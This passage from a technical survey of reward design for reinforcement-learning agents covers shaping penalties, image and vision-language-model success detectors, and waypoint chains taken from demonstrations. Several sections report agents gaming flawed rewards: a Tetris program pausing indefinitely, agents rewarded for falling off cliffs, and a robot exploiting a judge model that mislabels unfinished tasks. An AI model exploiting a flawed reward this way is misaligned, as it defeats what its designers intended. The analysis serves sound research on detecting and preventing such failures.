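The small per-step penalty that designers often add to make the agent hurry can also make an ending attractive, even without potentials. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step, γ is 1, and reaching an exit 30 steps away gives a reward of 10. A pit two steps away ends the episode with no reward. Walking to the exit returns −20 and jumping into the pit returns −2, so the agent learns to jump into the pit. The exit is 28 steps farther away than the pit, so the penalty must stay below 10/28, or about 0.36 per step, for the exit to give the higher return.

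A reward for surviving has the opposite effect. If the same game has a limit of 200 steps, an agent that takes the exit after 30 steps gives up 170 steps of survival rewards. It will avoid the exit if the survival reward is more than about 0.06 per step. The Pac-Man agent that concentrated on dodging the ghost had a similar incentive.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) connect these cases to potentials in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a constant c to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step corresponds to a potential of 1 in every state, including the final ones. This doesn't change which policy is best in an endless game. In a game that ends after n steps, however, it leaves an extra term of γⁿ in the return, which is larger the sooner the game ends, whether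 the agent wins or loses. A survival reward of 0.01 per step corresponds to a potential of −1, so the agent gains by delaying any ending.

An agent may find a way to postpone the end of an episode indefinitely. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games by searching for button presses that increase a measure of progress, which it derives from a recording of a person playing. Murphy assumed that winning always means that some value in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory goes up, such as the score, the level number or the player's position. The program looks for lists of memory locations whose values, compared in order, rose during the recording, with earlier entries taking priority. A list that starts with the world number and then the level number correctly ranks level 2-1 above level 1-4, although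 the level number has fallen.

When the program played Tetris, it paused the game just before it would have lost, and left it paused. A likely explanation is that pausing freezes the values the program was tracking, while losing would have lowered some of them. Waiting carried no penalty, so the program gained nothing by resuming. A penalty for each step would have discouraged pausing, but it would also have encouraged losing right away. Removing the program's access to the pause button is a simpler fix.

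The same paper shows how much the ends of a telescoping sum can matter. Murphy weighted each list of memory locations by the sum of its changes from frame to frame, which equals its last value minus its first. His code mistakenly started the sum from zero, so it gave credit to lists that began high and never improved. He says correcting this greatly improved the program's play.

### How large the potentials should be

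Even a perfect potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as its potential. The agent learned quickly when all its value estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the estimates start too high, trying any action at first lowers its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the first action it tries gets a higher estimate than the others, even if it leads the wrong way.

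On the first visit to a state, an action's estimate rises only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting value. From this, Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the size of the potentials. If the goal pays 1, everything else pays 0 and the estimates start at 0, the potentials of non-final states should lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the doorway beside the exit has a potential of 10. Moving from the doorway to the exit then gives a shaped reward of 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent's first win lowers its estimate of the winning move. The exit is still the best choice, because the agent will lose the 10 whatever it does, but it may take a long time to learn this.

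Shaping can also penalize small steps toward the goal. Because γ is below 1, a move from a state with positive potential earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 0.9 beside the goal. Almost every correct move earns a positive shaping reward on a 100-step path, but on a 300-step path the shaping reward for correct moves becomes negative once the potential passes about 0.3, roughly a third of the way there.

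Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potentials of all non-final states to offset a poor starting value estimate or a fixed reward per step. The potentials of final states must stay at zero, so the change shifts the shaped reward for every ending by the same amount. With a reward of −1 per step, γ at 0.99 and estimates that start at 0, it adds 100 to the shaped reward for entering either the pit or the exit. They consider the method less suitable when episodes are short or when it matters which ending the agent reaches.

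### Potentials from a vision-language model

Someone still has to choose a potential for every state. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to help do this. The model received a short description of the goal and two images from the agent's attempts, and chose the image that showed more progress. A smaller network learned from these choices to score each image. Müller and Kudenko limited the scores to between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and set the potential of every final state to zero.

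The experiments tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks, which have sparse rewards like those in many games. The robot earned 1 for every step on which an object was in its target position and 0 otherwise. For comparison, other agents were trained on this sparse reward alone, on a detailed reward designed by people, and on the sparse reward plus the network's score used directly as a reward. Each version was run five times. The experiments also checked the model's choices by having it compare 100 images per task in every pairing and order. Always choosing the first image, or always the second, would be right 49.5% of the time.

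| Task | Correct choices | Scores as potentials, against the sparse reward | Scores as direct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster | Similar gain |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster, and better than the human-designed reward | Interfered with learning |
| Window | 54.7% | Faster | Similar gain |
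| Door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Could do worse than the sparse reward |
| Drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Could do worse than the sparse reward |

The model's accuracy does not explain all the differences in the last column. Direct rewards worked for the window, where the model was right on 54.7% of pairs, but not for the burner, where it was right on 70.2%. The type of error may matter as much as the number of errors. In the button, window, door and drawer tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which image came second.

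In another test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran each setting 20 times. The agents learned clearly faster when the accuracy was 60% or higher. When most choices were wrong, the agents tended to start out worse than those with the sparse reward, but they still learned the task, even when every choice was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading rewards may have made the agents explore more.

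These tasks are a limited test of the problem with endings, because every episode ran for a fixed 280 or 500 steps and the robot could not end one early by doing the wrong thing. A game with pits would be a harder test, especially if the program failed to recognise some pits as final states.

### Potentials that change during training

The potentials in this experiment also changed as the network learned from new comparisons. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that changing potentials can preserve the best policies, but Bahrpeyma stresses that the designer has to compute the rewards in a particular way. If Φₖ is the version in use at step k, the shaping reward for that step must be

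F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The correct rule uses the same version of the potential when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. Suppose γ is 1 and an update raises a state's potential from 2 to 5 as the agent arrives. If the program adds 2 to the reward when the agent arrives and subtracts 5 when it leaves, the agent's total reward ends up 3 lower. The correct rule adds 5 and subtracts 5.

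The potentials must also stay within fixed bounds, and in a game that ends, the final potential must not depend on what the agent did. A network that learns potentials from images will not necessarily give final states a potential of zero, so the designer has to set those values separately.

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. The program can instead recompute both terms with the latest potential. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards after each update. According to Bahrpeyma, recomputing both terms gives a valid fixed-potential reward at that moment, but the agent then faces a slightly different learning problem after every update. Each of these problems has the same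 best policies, but neither proof shows that a neural network will learn them while its rewards keep changing.

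## Recognising the goal from an image

A designer who can't read a game's internal state can instead define the goal with an image, often the terminal frame (the last frame of a winning episode). The program rewards the agent when the agent's current screen looks similar enough to that image. A single screenshot is easy to obtain, but the program then has to determine which differences between the two images matter.

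### From two screens to a reward

The program encodes each screen as a list of numbers, measures the distance between the two lists, and rewards the agent if that distance is small:

r = 1 if d(f(o), f(g)) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

Here o is the current screen, g is the goal picture, f is the encoder and δ is the threshold.

The simplest encoder lists the brightness of every pixel. A learned embedding is a shorter list produced by a neural network, which is trained to give similar lists to screens showing the same situation. A success classifier learns from labelled examples of winning and non-winning screens, so it needs no goal picture when it runs. It outputs a probability of success, which the program compares with a threshold. A vision-language model can also judge success from a written description of the goal, often without any training on the game.

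The designer could also drop the threshold and reward closeness to the goal, which gives the agent some guidance before it succeeds. Trott and colleagues tried this in a maze, using the distance between the agent's final position and the goal. The agent learned to follow a corridor along the top of the maze, which brought it closer to the goal, but it did not reach the goal in any of five runs. When they played each episode twice from the same start and reduced the penalty for an attempt that ended far from the other, all five runs found the goal. Image similarity can create the same dead end, for instance if the first room of a game looks a lot like the last.

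### What a screen leaves out

Two different states can produce the same screen, in which case every encoder gives them the same reward. Suppose the exit in the two-room game works only if the player is carrying a gem, and the gem is visible only in a menu. A player standing on the exit looks the same with or without the gem. A screen may also not show which way the player is facing, how many laps a car has completed, or whether the player has spoken to a character who unlocks the ending.

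*VideoGameBench* (2025), a benchmark of popular video games for vision-language models, gives its agent several recent frames and observations because the games often require context that the current screen doesn't show. Recent frames can show speed and direction, but not an event from an hour earlier.

A goal can also specify too much. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) presents a wrapper, a program that sits between the agent and an ordinary game. The wrapper ignores the game's rewards and gives the agent observations to reach as goals. These observations are short lists of numbers rather than images. The agent succeeds by matching the goal exactly in grid games, or by coming close enough in games with continuous movement.

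On a small cliff-walking grid, these agents found the best policy slightly sooner than a standard agent that received the game's own reward. On a slippery frozen lake, most versions took two to three times as long as the standard agent to reach a similar score. In the third game, a car had to climb the steeper of two hills and could arrive at any speed. Each goal specified a position and a speed, so a car that reached the top too fast missed the goal even though it had completed the game. The wrapped agents reached the top only intermittently, but the standard agent reached it in only two of eight runs, so the goal format was not the only difficulty. Åström and colleagues are now working on goals that cover a range of values.

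### Small details that decide the game

Even when the screen shows everything, the important part may be tiny. Atari agents commonly receive each frame as an 84-by-84 grid of 7,056 grey pixels. A key icon of 20 pixels takes up 0.28% of that image.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the program adds up the squared differences between pixels. A missing key adds at most 20 to the distance. A 10-by-10-pixel enemy in a different place can add 200, because pixels change both where it was and where it is now. The program may therefore need a threshold as high as 200 to accept a real win with the enemy in a different place. With that threshold, it will also accept a screen that matches the goal image except for the missing key.

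Cropping can fix this case. If the program compares only the strip that displays the player's items, say 84 by 8 pixels, the enemy no longer affects the comparison and the key takes up 3% of the cropped image. But the designer has to know in advance which part of the screen to compare.

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, trained an encoder to find the relevant parts of the screen by itself. At the start of each episode, the agent received a goal picture of a screen it had seen before. After a fixed number of steps, a second network had to pick out the goal picture from a set of decoys, given only the agent's final screen. The agent's reward was the similarity between the final screen and the goal in that network's embedding.

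This favours whatever the agent can control. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent can move its submarine to the place shown in the picture, which helps the second network identify the goal. The agent can't arrange the fish, so their positions help little. The trained agent matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish.

Warde-Farley and colleagues tested the method on fixed sets of goal pictures from Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. An attempt counted as a success if the character's final position was within 10% of the playable area's width and height from its position in the picture. Their agent reached a large share of the goals in both games. Agents that used pixel distance, or either of two other learned rewards, didn't reliably reach them in either game.

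The test checked only the character's position, so it gives little evidence about keys. An agent that had never picked one up would have had no screens with a key among its goals or decoys, and nothing in training would have led the encoder to represent one. The same method had mixed results elsewhere. In a cart-and-pole task, where the usual aim is to balance the pole, the agent learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. In a three-dimensional maze, it matched the position of the walls and the horizon without reaching the place in the picture.

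### Choosing the threshold

A looser threshold misses fewer successes but accepts more failures. The harm from each kind of error depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector at three threshold settings, with each of 10,000 episodes checked once.

| Setting | Wins accepted | Failures accepted | Share of rewards that are real, at 100 wins | At 5,000 wins |
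|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.1% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 70% | 1% | 41% | 98.6% |
| Loose | 95% | 5% | 16% | 95% |

The loose threshold looks good once the agent wins half its games, but at the start, five in six rewards are false. A designer who chooses the threshold by testing it on equal numbers of wins and failures will not see this high rate of false rewards early on.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the two errors by training a simulated robot arm to reach a point and randomly flipping some of its rewards. They rewarded some failures as successes (false positives) in one version and some successes as failures in the other. The arm still learned the task when a very large share of successes were missed, but its performance fell sharply as false positives became more common. A false positive gives the agent a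 wrong place to aim for, whereas after a missed success the agent can still learn from the successes that do earn a reward.

Lin and colleagues therefore rewarded only an exact match with the goal image, which almost never happens in continuous movement. To create successes, they used goal relabelling, in which the program replaced the original goal after an episode with an image the agent had reached, so that the agent could learn how to get there. In about 45% of the training examples, the new goal was the next image, which guaranteed a positive reward. Another 45% used an image from later in the episode, and the rest kept the original goal. The program also discarded examples in which the reward was negative but the agent's value estimates indicated that it was already at the goal.

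In three simulated tasks, this approach performed almost as well as an agent whose reward used the true positions. In the hardest task, pushing a rope into a given shape, three learned image rewards failed. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to agents exploiting states that scored well without reaching the goal. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

Exact matching also avoided a side effect of thresholds. In one version of the tests, an arm rewarded for coming within 5 centimetres of the target learned to stop at about that distance, while the arm trained on exact matches kept getting closer. A game agent rewarded for coming within one square of the exit may likewise learn to stand next to it.

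The method suits robot arms better than many games. Lin and colleagues argue that an exact match can never be a false positive, but they assume that each image corresponds to a single state. If the gem is hidden in a menu, an exact match could still reward a failure. Relabelling also trains the agent only on images it has reached, which may not include the winning screen. In Trott and colleagues' maze, an agent with relabelled goals learned to reach the real goal in only one of five runs.

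Missed successes do more harm when wins are this rare. If an agent wins by chance once in 10,000 episodes and the detector misses 90% of wins, the first real reward takes 100,000 episodes on average. Early training needs a strict threshold to keep out false rewards, but that threshold can also leave the agent with almost no rewards.

### How small error rates add up

A program that checks every frame has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 0.1% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 frames is

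1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

To keep that chance below 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 frames. Checking only the last frame reduces the chance to 0.1%, provided the agent is still at the goal when the episode ends. Warde-Farley and colleagues scored only the last frame.

In a real game, neighbouring frames look alike, so the detector's errors are correlated. False successes therefore cluster in fewer episodes, but they are also repeatable. If the detector mistakes a certain ledge for the exit, it will probably do so every time. An agent that moves at random might spend 0.1% of its time on the ledge. Once it has learned that standing there is rewarded, it might spend most of the episode there, and the measured error rate then rises from 0.1% to well over half, even though the detector has not changed. An error rate from a fixed set of test images is therefore a poor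 guide to how the detector will perform after the agent has been trained.

### A detector that rewarded falling

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, the grid puzzles of Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Their agents followed a written walkthrough, and a detector compared the agent's play with the current instruction. There were two kinds of detector. One used a single frame, and the other used changes over a short stretch of play. Both relied on models that had learned to match images or video with text and were then trained further on expert play from each game.

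The researchers then took clips that matched their instructions and made them no longer match by reversing the clips, cutting them short, changing the order of the steps, or adding "do not" to the instruction. The detectors still gave many of these pairs high scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal was to take the key and leave the room, agents collected rewards over large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

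Huang and colleagues made three changes. They set a high threshold from the scores of genuine successes, rewarded each instruction only once, and reduced the reward for any instruction that the detector accepted too often:

reward = max(1 − p, 0) if the score passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the share of recent steps on which the detector accepted that instruction. If it accepts "climb the ladder" on 5% of steps, the reward is 0.95, and at 70% the reward drops to 0.30.

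The table lists the scores of agents that used the same learning algorithm with different extra rewards. The curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching new situations and uses no detector.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Single-frame detector | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Repaired single-frame detector | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
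| Repaired single-frame detector and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Repaired clip detector and curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

With the original single-frame detector, agents did worse in all three games than agents with no extra reward. The repair alone helped most in Minigrid, where it tripled the detector's score, but that was still well below the score for curiosity. Combining the repaired detector with curiosity in Minigrid was barely better than curiosity alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the repair alone raised the score by only 14%, but the combination scored over 50% more than curiosity alone. In Crafter, agents with even the best repaired version scored lower than agents with no extra reward. The penalty for frequent rewards made the single-frame detector worse in Crafter, perhaps because a survival game requires some actions repeatedly, and the penalty applies to frequent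 successes as well as frequent mistakes.

The threshold has a similar weakness because Huang and colleagues set it using only genuine successes. It limits how many genuine successes the detector misses, provided the agent's successes resemble the expert's, but it does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the comparison of errors, starting from a perfect detector. Removing some of the correct rewards did less damage than adding small, one-time rewards at wrong locations, which agrees with the robot-arm result. However, they acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct play can sometimes help exploration.

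### Vision-language models as judges

Measurements from games suggest that newer vision-language models still accept many failures, even though they can answer questions about a whole video and so should be harder to fool than a similarity score. *SWE-Game* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build games, used 1,200 statements about 100 games. People had labelled each statement as correct or defective. A model that judged from video caught 75.4% of the defects, so it accepted about one broken feature in four. It also rejected nearly a fifth of the features that worked.

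*PlaySuite* (2026) tested four video judges on 60 gameplay recordings. The judges agreed with human annotators on 78% to 84% of yes-or-no questions about milestones. The annotators sometimes disagreed with one another about progress, so unclear cases may explain part of the disagreement between judges and annotators.

These tests used fixed recordings, so no agent could learn to exploit the judge. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind did train an agent on a model's judgements. The agent played ASKA, a survival game it had not encountered before, and Google's Gemini model scored videos of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with people's preferences between pairs of videos. At first, the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored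 above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

The same model provided the training reward and the final scores, so an agent that had only learned to get high scores from that model could have produced the same rise. A separate test provides better evidence. People instructed an agent trained this way to advance through the game, and it got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

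Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, measured success independently of the reward. They asked models which of two Minecraft frames was closer to a goal, a test where guessing would be right about half the time. Across four tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 76% to 82% of the time. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, was right 50% to 64% of the time, and MineCLIP, a version trained on Minecraft videos, 39% to 56%.

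They also trained agents on several rewards. One was the score from a network that had learned from a vision-language model's choices to rate single frames. Their own method combined a score of this kind with the output of a second network, which compared the current frame with an earlier one and gave 1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regress and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
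|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success only | 84% | 37% | 47% | 15% |
| CLIP similarity | 59% | 37% | 40% | 2% |
| MineCLIP similarity | 11% | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Learned score for single frames | 53% | 50% | 47% | 29% |
| Learned score plus comparison of frames | 85% | 95% | 70% | 52% |

The combined reward did at least as well as the true sparse reward on every task, probably because it guided the agent before its first success. Comparing frames also helps when no single frame shows progress. In a small test world where the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring, comparing frames worked but scoring single frames failed. The Minecraft results are rough because each figure averages only three runs, with five test episodes from the best version of the agent in each run.

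Robot training can fail badly when the reward comes from a model that only judges whether the task is complete. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained an agent to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model as the success detector. The reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model often labelled the task complete while the robot was still picking up the nut. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a model built for robotics gave the maximum score to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it was supposed to be on.

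By contrast, *WorldGym* (2025) found that GPT-4o made very few false positives on recorded robot videos. The models and tasks differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The recordings also didn't come from a robot that was being trained with GPT-4o's judgments as its reward.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the errors by rewriting the instruction they gave the model. They cut each of a few successful demonstrations into clips that stopped at every possible point, which produced many examples of unfinished attempts. A second model proposed new wordings, and the program kept those with the best score:

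score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

A perfect instruction scores 1.01. One that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, the same as one that makes it accept every success and 1% of failures. The search can therefore get stuck on an instruction that makes the model never give a reward, so it was run several times and the best result was kept. The new instructions improved learning in simulation and worked on a real robot. One recorded win in a game would likewise provide plenty of unfinished clips, but they would all show competent play and would not include failures such as a player falling off a cliff.

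Other fixes also reduce false positives at the risk of missing real successes. *VLAW* (2026) found that its model output "yes" too readily, so it counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This reduced false positives substantially, but the plain yes-or-no answers had already missed 7 of 22 successes, and a stricter cut-off can't recover them. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports a 9% rate of false successes for its own model, compared with 35% to 42% for three others. Most of its remaining failures came from scores that stayed too low to guide the robot.

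*ZeroGUI* (2025), which trained agents to use computer programs, gave its judge model every screenshot from an attempt and took a majority vote over several answers. If three votes were independent and each was wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting would not help if a misleading screen caused the model to make the same mistake every time.

### Checking more than the screen

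If the designer has access to the game's data, a program can avoid many of these errors by reading the state directly. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, adds code to each game to report whether play has ended and the values that matter for the task. Checks that run code are not perfect either, and missed 6% of the defects in the human-labelled sample from SWE-Game.

*FlashAdventure* (2025) checks hidden information in adventure games another way. After an agent stops playing, a second agent with a list of the game's milestones takes over from the final state. It can click, type and look around to check what the first agent achieved, such as whether a puzzle is complete. Its verdicts agreed with human judgements in 94% of 300 samples from 34 games. In the earlier example, such a judge could open the menu and look for the gem. It would have more trouble with a condition that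 leaves no trace in the final state, such as finishing a level without taking damage.

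## Chains of waypoints taken from demonstrations

A recording of a winning run contains the whole route as well as the final frame. A designer can cut the route into waypoints and reward the agent for reaching each one in turn, which replaces one long search with many short ones. But the agent can reach a waypoint in a state that makes the next one unreachable.

### Cutting a recording into waypoints

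*Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2022) presents DCIL, an algorithm that needs only one recorded demonstration. It needs the states the demonstrator passed through, but not the actions.

The designer chooses which features of the state a waypoint should specify. For a car in a maze, these might be its two position coordinates. The program then cuts the recorded route through those coordinates into pieces of equal length and makes the end of each piece a waypoint. The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives the current waypoint as an input. It receives a reward of 1 for coming within a set distance of the waypoint and 0 otherwise.

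The agent practises the pieces separately. A simulator places it in the recorded state at the start of a piece and gives it 25% more steps than the demonstrator took. The program picks a piece more often if the agent tends to fail it.

A waypoint specifies very little of the state. In a task where a simulated robot arm puts an object on a shelf, the state consists of 604 numbers, but a waypoint contains only the gripper's position and whether it is holding the object. An earlier algorithm required the agent to come close to complete recorded states. Chenu and colleagues say it struggled with complex robots because matching so many numbers at once is very hard.

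### Arriving in the wrong state

Leaving out features makes a waypoint easier to reach, but some of those features may matter for the next piece. The car in the maze moves forward at a constant speed and can only steer. If a waypoint near a wall is defined only by its coordinates, the car earns 1 for reaching it, whichever way it is facing. But a car that arrives facing the wall, rather than along the corridor, may hit the wall before it can turn.

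In *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration*, Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2022) call every state that satisfies a waypoint a success state. A success state is valid if the agent can reach the next waypoint from it, and invalid otherwise.

The two-room game can produce the same failure. If the waypoints specify only the player's position, an agent can walk the recorded route without picking up the key and still earn every reward as far as the locked door. This agent could go back for the key, so its arrival at the door may become valid once it has learned to do that. The car facing the wall cannot recover however much the agent trains, so the agent has to learn to avoid arrivals of that kind.

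### Making the next waypoint count

If the episode ends at each waypoint, the agent has no reason to care how it arrives. The second version of the algorithm, DCIL-II, changes this in three steps:

1. The state includes the number of the current waypoint.
2. When the agent reaches that waypoint, it earns 1, the number goes up by one, and the episode continues with the next waypoint as the goal.
3. Only the last waypoint ends the episode as a success.

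If a step takes the agent from state s to a success state s′ for waypoint gᵢ, the estimated value of that step is now

V(s, gᵢ) = 1 + γV(s′, gᵢ₊₁)

The second term depends on the agent's state when it arrives. With two waypoints and γ = 1, a valid arrival at the first is worth 2 and an invalid arrival is worth 1. Once the agent has reached the second waypoint a few times, this difference spreads back to earlier steps, and the agent learns to turn the car before it arrives.

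Discounting limits how many extra steps the agent will take to make a valid arrival. Suppose the second waypoint is ten steps from a valid arrival at the first, and γ is 0.9, the setting that Chenu and colleagues used in the maze. A valid arrival is worth 1 + 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.35, and an invalid one is worth 1. If turning the car the right way adds two steps to the approach, the valid arrival is still worth more, at 1.09. With three extra steps, its value falls to 0.98 and the agent does better by driving at the wall. With γ at 0.98, their setting for robots, up to 29 extra steps would be worthwhile. A longer chain makes more extra steps worthwhile, because a valid arrival then leads to more than one further reward.

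The first version of DCIL used a bonus for the same purpose. It treated each waypoint as an ending, but the reward there was 1 plus the estimated value of pursuing the next waypoint from the arrival state. This worked less well with goal relabelling, which trains the agent on places it reached by accident, because relabelled goals carried no bonus. The agent therefore prepared for the next piece only when it was aiming at a recorded waypoint.

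DCIL-II moves on to the next waypoint after a relabelled goal too, so the agent needs the waypoint number. The agent could reach the same accidental goal while attempting waypoint 3 or waypoint 7. The next goal would be waypoint 4 in the first case and waypoint 8 in the second, and without the number the agent would have to learn a single value for both cases.

None of this helps if the agent cannot observe the feature that makes an arrival invalid, as with the gem that is visible only in a menu.

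### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Chenu and colleagues tested the first version in the maze with ten recordings and three runs for each. Only the full algorithm reproduced the whole route in every run, and removing the bonus hurt performance most. The full algorithm also let the agent continue from wherever it had arrived, which gave it practice with imperfect arrivals and sped up early learning. The algorithm solved the maze within 100,000 steps, while three other methods of learning from one recording had not solved it after a million.

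On the shelf task, the first version learned about a thousand times faster than Backplay, a method that starts episodes near the end of a recording and gradually moves the start back. This comparison is less reliable because Chenu and colleagues took the Backplay results from another paper and could not reproduce them with that paper's code. They also left out the roughly 10% of their own runs in which the value estimates diverged.

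DCIL-II learned both tasks faster than the first version. It also beat a variant without relabelling and a variant in which each waypoint was an ending with no bonus. It trained Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, to walk 15 metres through 19 waypoints in about 707,000 steps. The recorded demonstration came from an agent that had trained for 18 million steps on a detailed reward designed by hand, so the 707,000 steps cover only the learning done once a good recording was available.

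The algorithm also depends on starting each piece from a recorded state. That state is a valid arrival at the previous waypoint, because the demonstrator continued from it. By practising from it, the agent learns that this kind of arrival leads to further rewards. *Single-Reset Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (Chenu, Serris and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when every episode has to start at the beginning. Until the agent has reached the second waypoint, valid and invalid arrivals at the first both have a value of about 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the valid ones. It also gets little practice with later waypoints. An agent that reaches each waypoint 90% of the time would attempt the 17th in only 19% of episodes.

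They tried three remedies. The first added the recorded states and actions to the training data. The second, for recordings without actions, raised the estimated value of each recorded state to the return the demonstrator would have earned from there. The third moved the agent on to the next waypoint after a near miss.

All three methods helped in the maze, and adding the recorded actions worked best in both tasks. On the shelf task, moving on after near misses worsened the results, and raising the values of recorded states succeeded in only 65% of runs. In the failed runs, the agent rarely came near the recorded states, so their high values did not affect its behaviour. The recorded approach to the object was slow, whereas discounting encouraged the agent to hurry.

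Emulators for old consoles can usually save and restore any state, so this restriction matters less for Atari games than for physical robots or online games.

### Stored states in Montezuma's Revenge

In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never reaches the first key. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, made waypoints for the game from a single online video, without access to the player's actions or the game's internal state. To compare the video with the agent's screen, they trained an encoder on three videos of the game. It learned by estimating the time between two frames, or between a frame and a snippet of sound.

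Training with sound made the encoder respond more strongly to the key and to its place in the inventory. This helps distinguish valid arrivals from invalid ones, because a player with the key should go somewhere different from a player without it.

The program placed a waypoint every 16 frames and gave a reward of 0.5 when the agent's screen matched one of the next two. The agent could be rewarded only once for each waypoint. Because the episode continued after each match, the value of later waypoints influenced earlier choices, much as in DCIL-II.

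Salimans and Chen trained the agent on the game's own score and used their recorded game only as a source of starting points, with no rewards for reaching waypoints. Episodes began near the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of attempts scored as much as the demonstrator had from that point on, the program moved the start earlier. In the cliff problem from the first section, this method reduces the search from the order of 2ᴺ steps to the order of N², or from about a million to a few hundred for N = 20.

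In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), Hosu and Rebedea had already started episodes from states taken from human play, but they did not gradually move the starting point earlier, a step Salimans and Chen found essential. Aytar and colleagues tried restarting their agent partway through its own route and gained very little, perhaps because their waypoints already made each search short.

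Go-Explore finds its own states without a human recording. It groups similar states into cells and saves a way to reach each cell it has visited. It then returns to a promising cell, explores from there and saves any new cells it finds. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version for Montezuma's Revenge in which a cell records the room, the player's coordinates, the level and the keys. Including the keys separates states where the player can open a door from states where the player cannot.

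This exploration produces a route rather than a policy, and the route may fail if the game responds slightly differently the next time. The first version of Go-Explore therefore trained a policy by moving the starting point back along the route, as Salimans and Chen had done. In Uber's announcement of the method, Stanley and Clune reported a best score of over 2,000,000 and the average in the table below.

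| Method | Reward | Score | Disturbance during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video waypoints | Waypoints only | 37,233 | Random wait at the start |
| Video waypoints | Waypoints and game score | 58,175 | Random wait at the start |
| Starts moved back along a recording | Game score | 74,500 | None added |
| The same agent | Game score | 10,000 | Each frame has a 25% chance of repeating the last action |
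| The same agent | Game score | 8,400 | 1% of actions are random |
| Go-Explore | Game score | Over 400,000 | Random wait at the start |

The 74,500 is the score of one game, while the other figures are averages. The tests also differ in difficulty. When Salimans and Chen added a random wait at the start, most of their agent's attempts still matched the recording's score of 71,500. Repeating actions at random cut the same agent's score to 10,000. A good score after a random wait is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with mistimed actions. Salimans and Chen report anecdotally that such disturbances also lower human scores, but by less.

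It is also hard to tell from the scores how an agent earned its points. The agent trained only on video waypoints never received the game score, so it picked up points because they lay on the expert's route. It improved the timing of its jumps over enemies but otherwise kept to that route. Salimans and Chen's agent collected more diamonds than the demonstrator had. It also discovered that a key reappears after enough time, which the two researchers had not known, and used this to take a different route. Its reward encouraged this behavior, whether or not the game's makers intended it.

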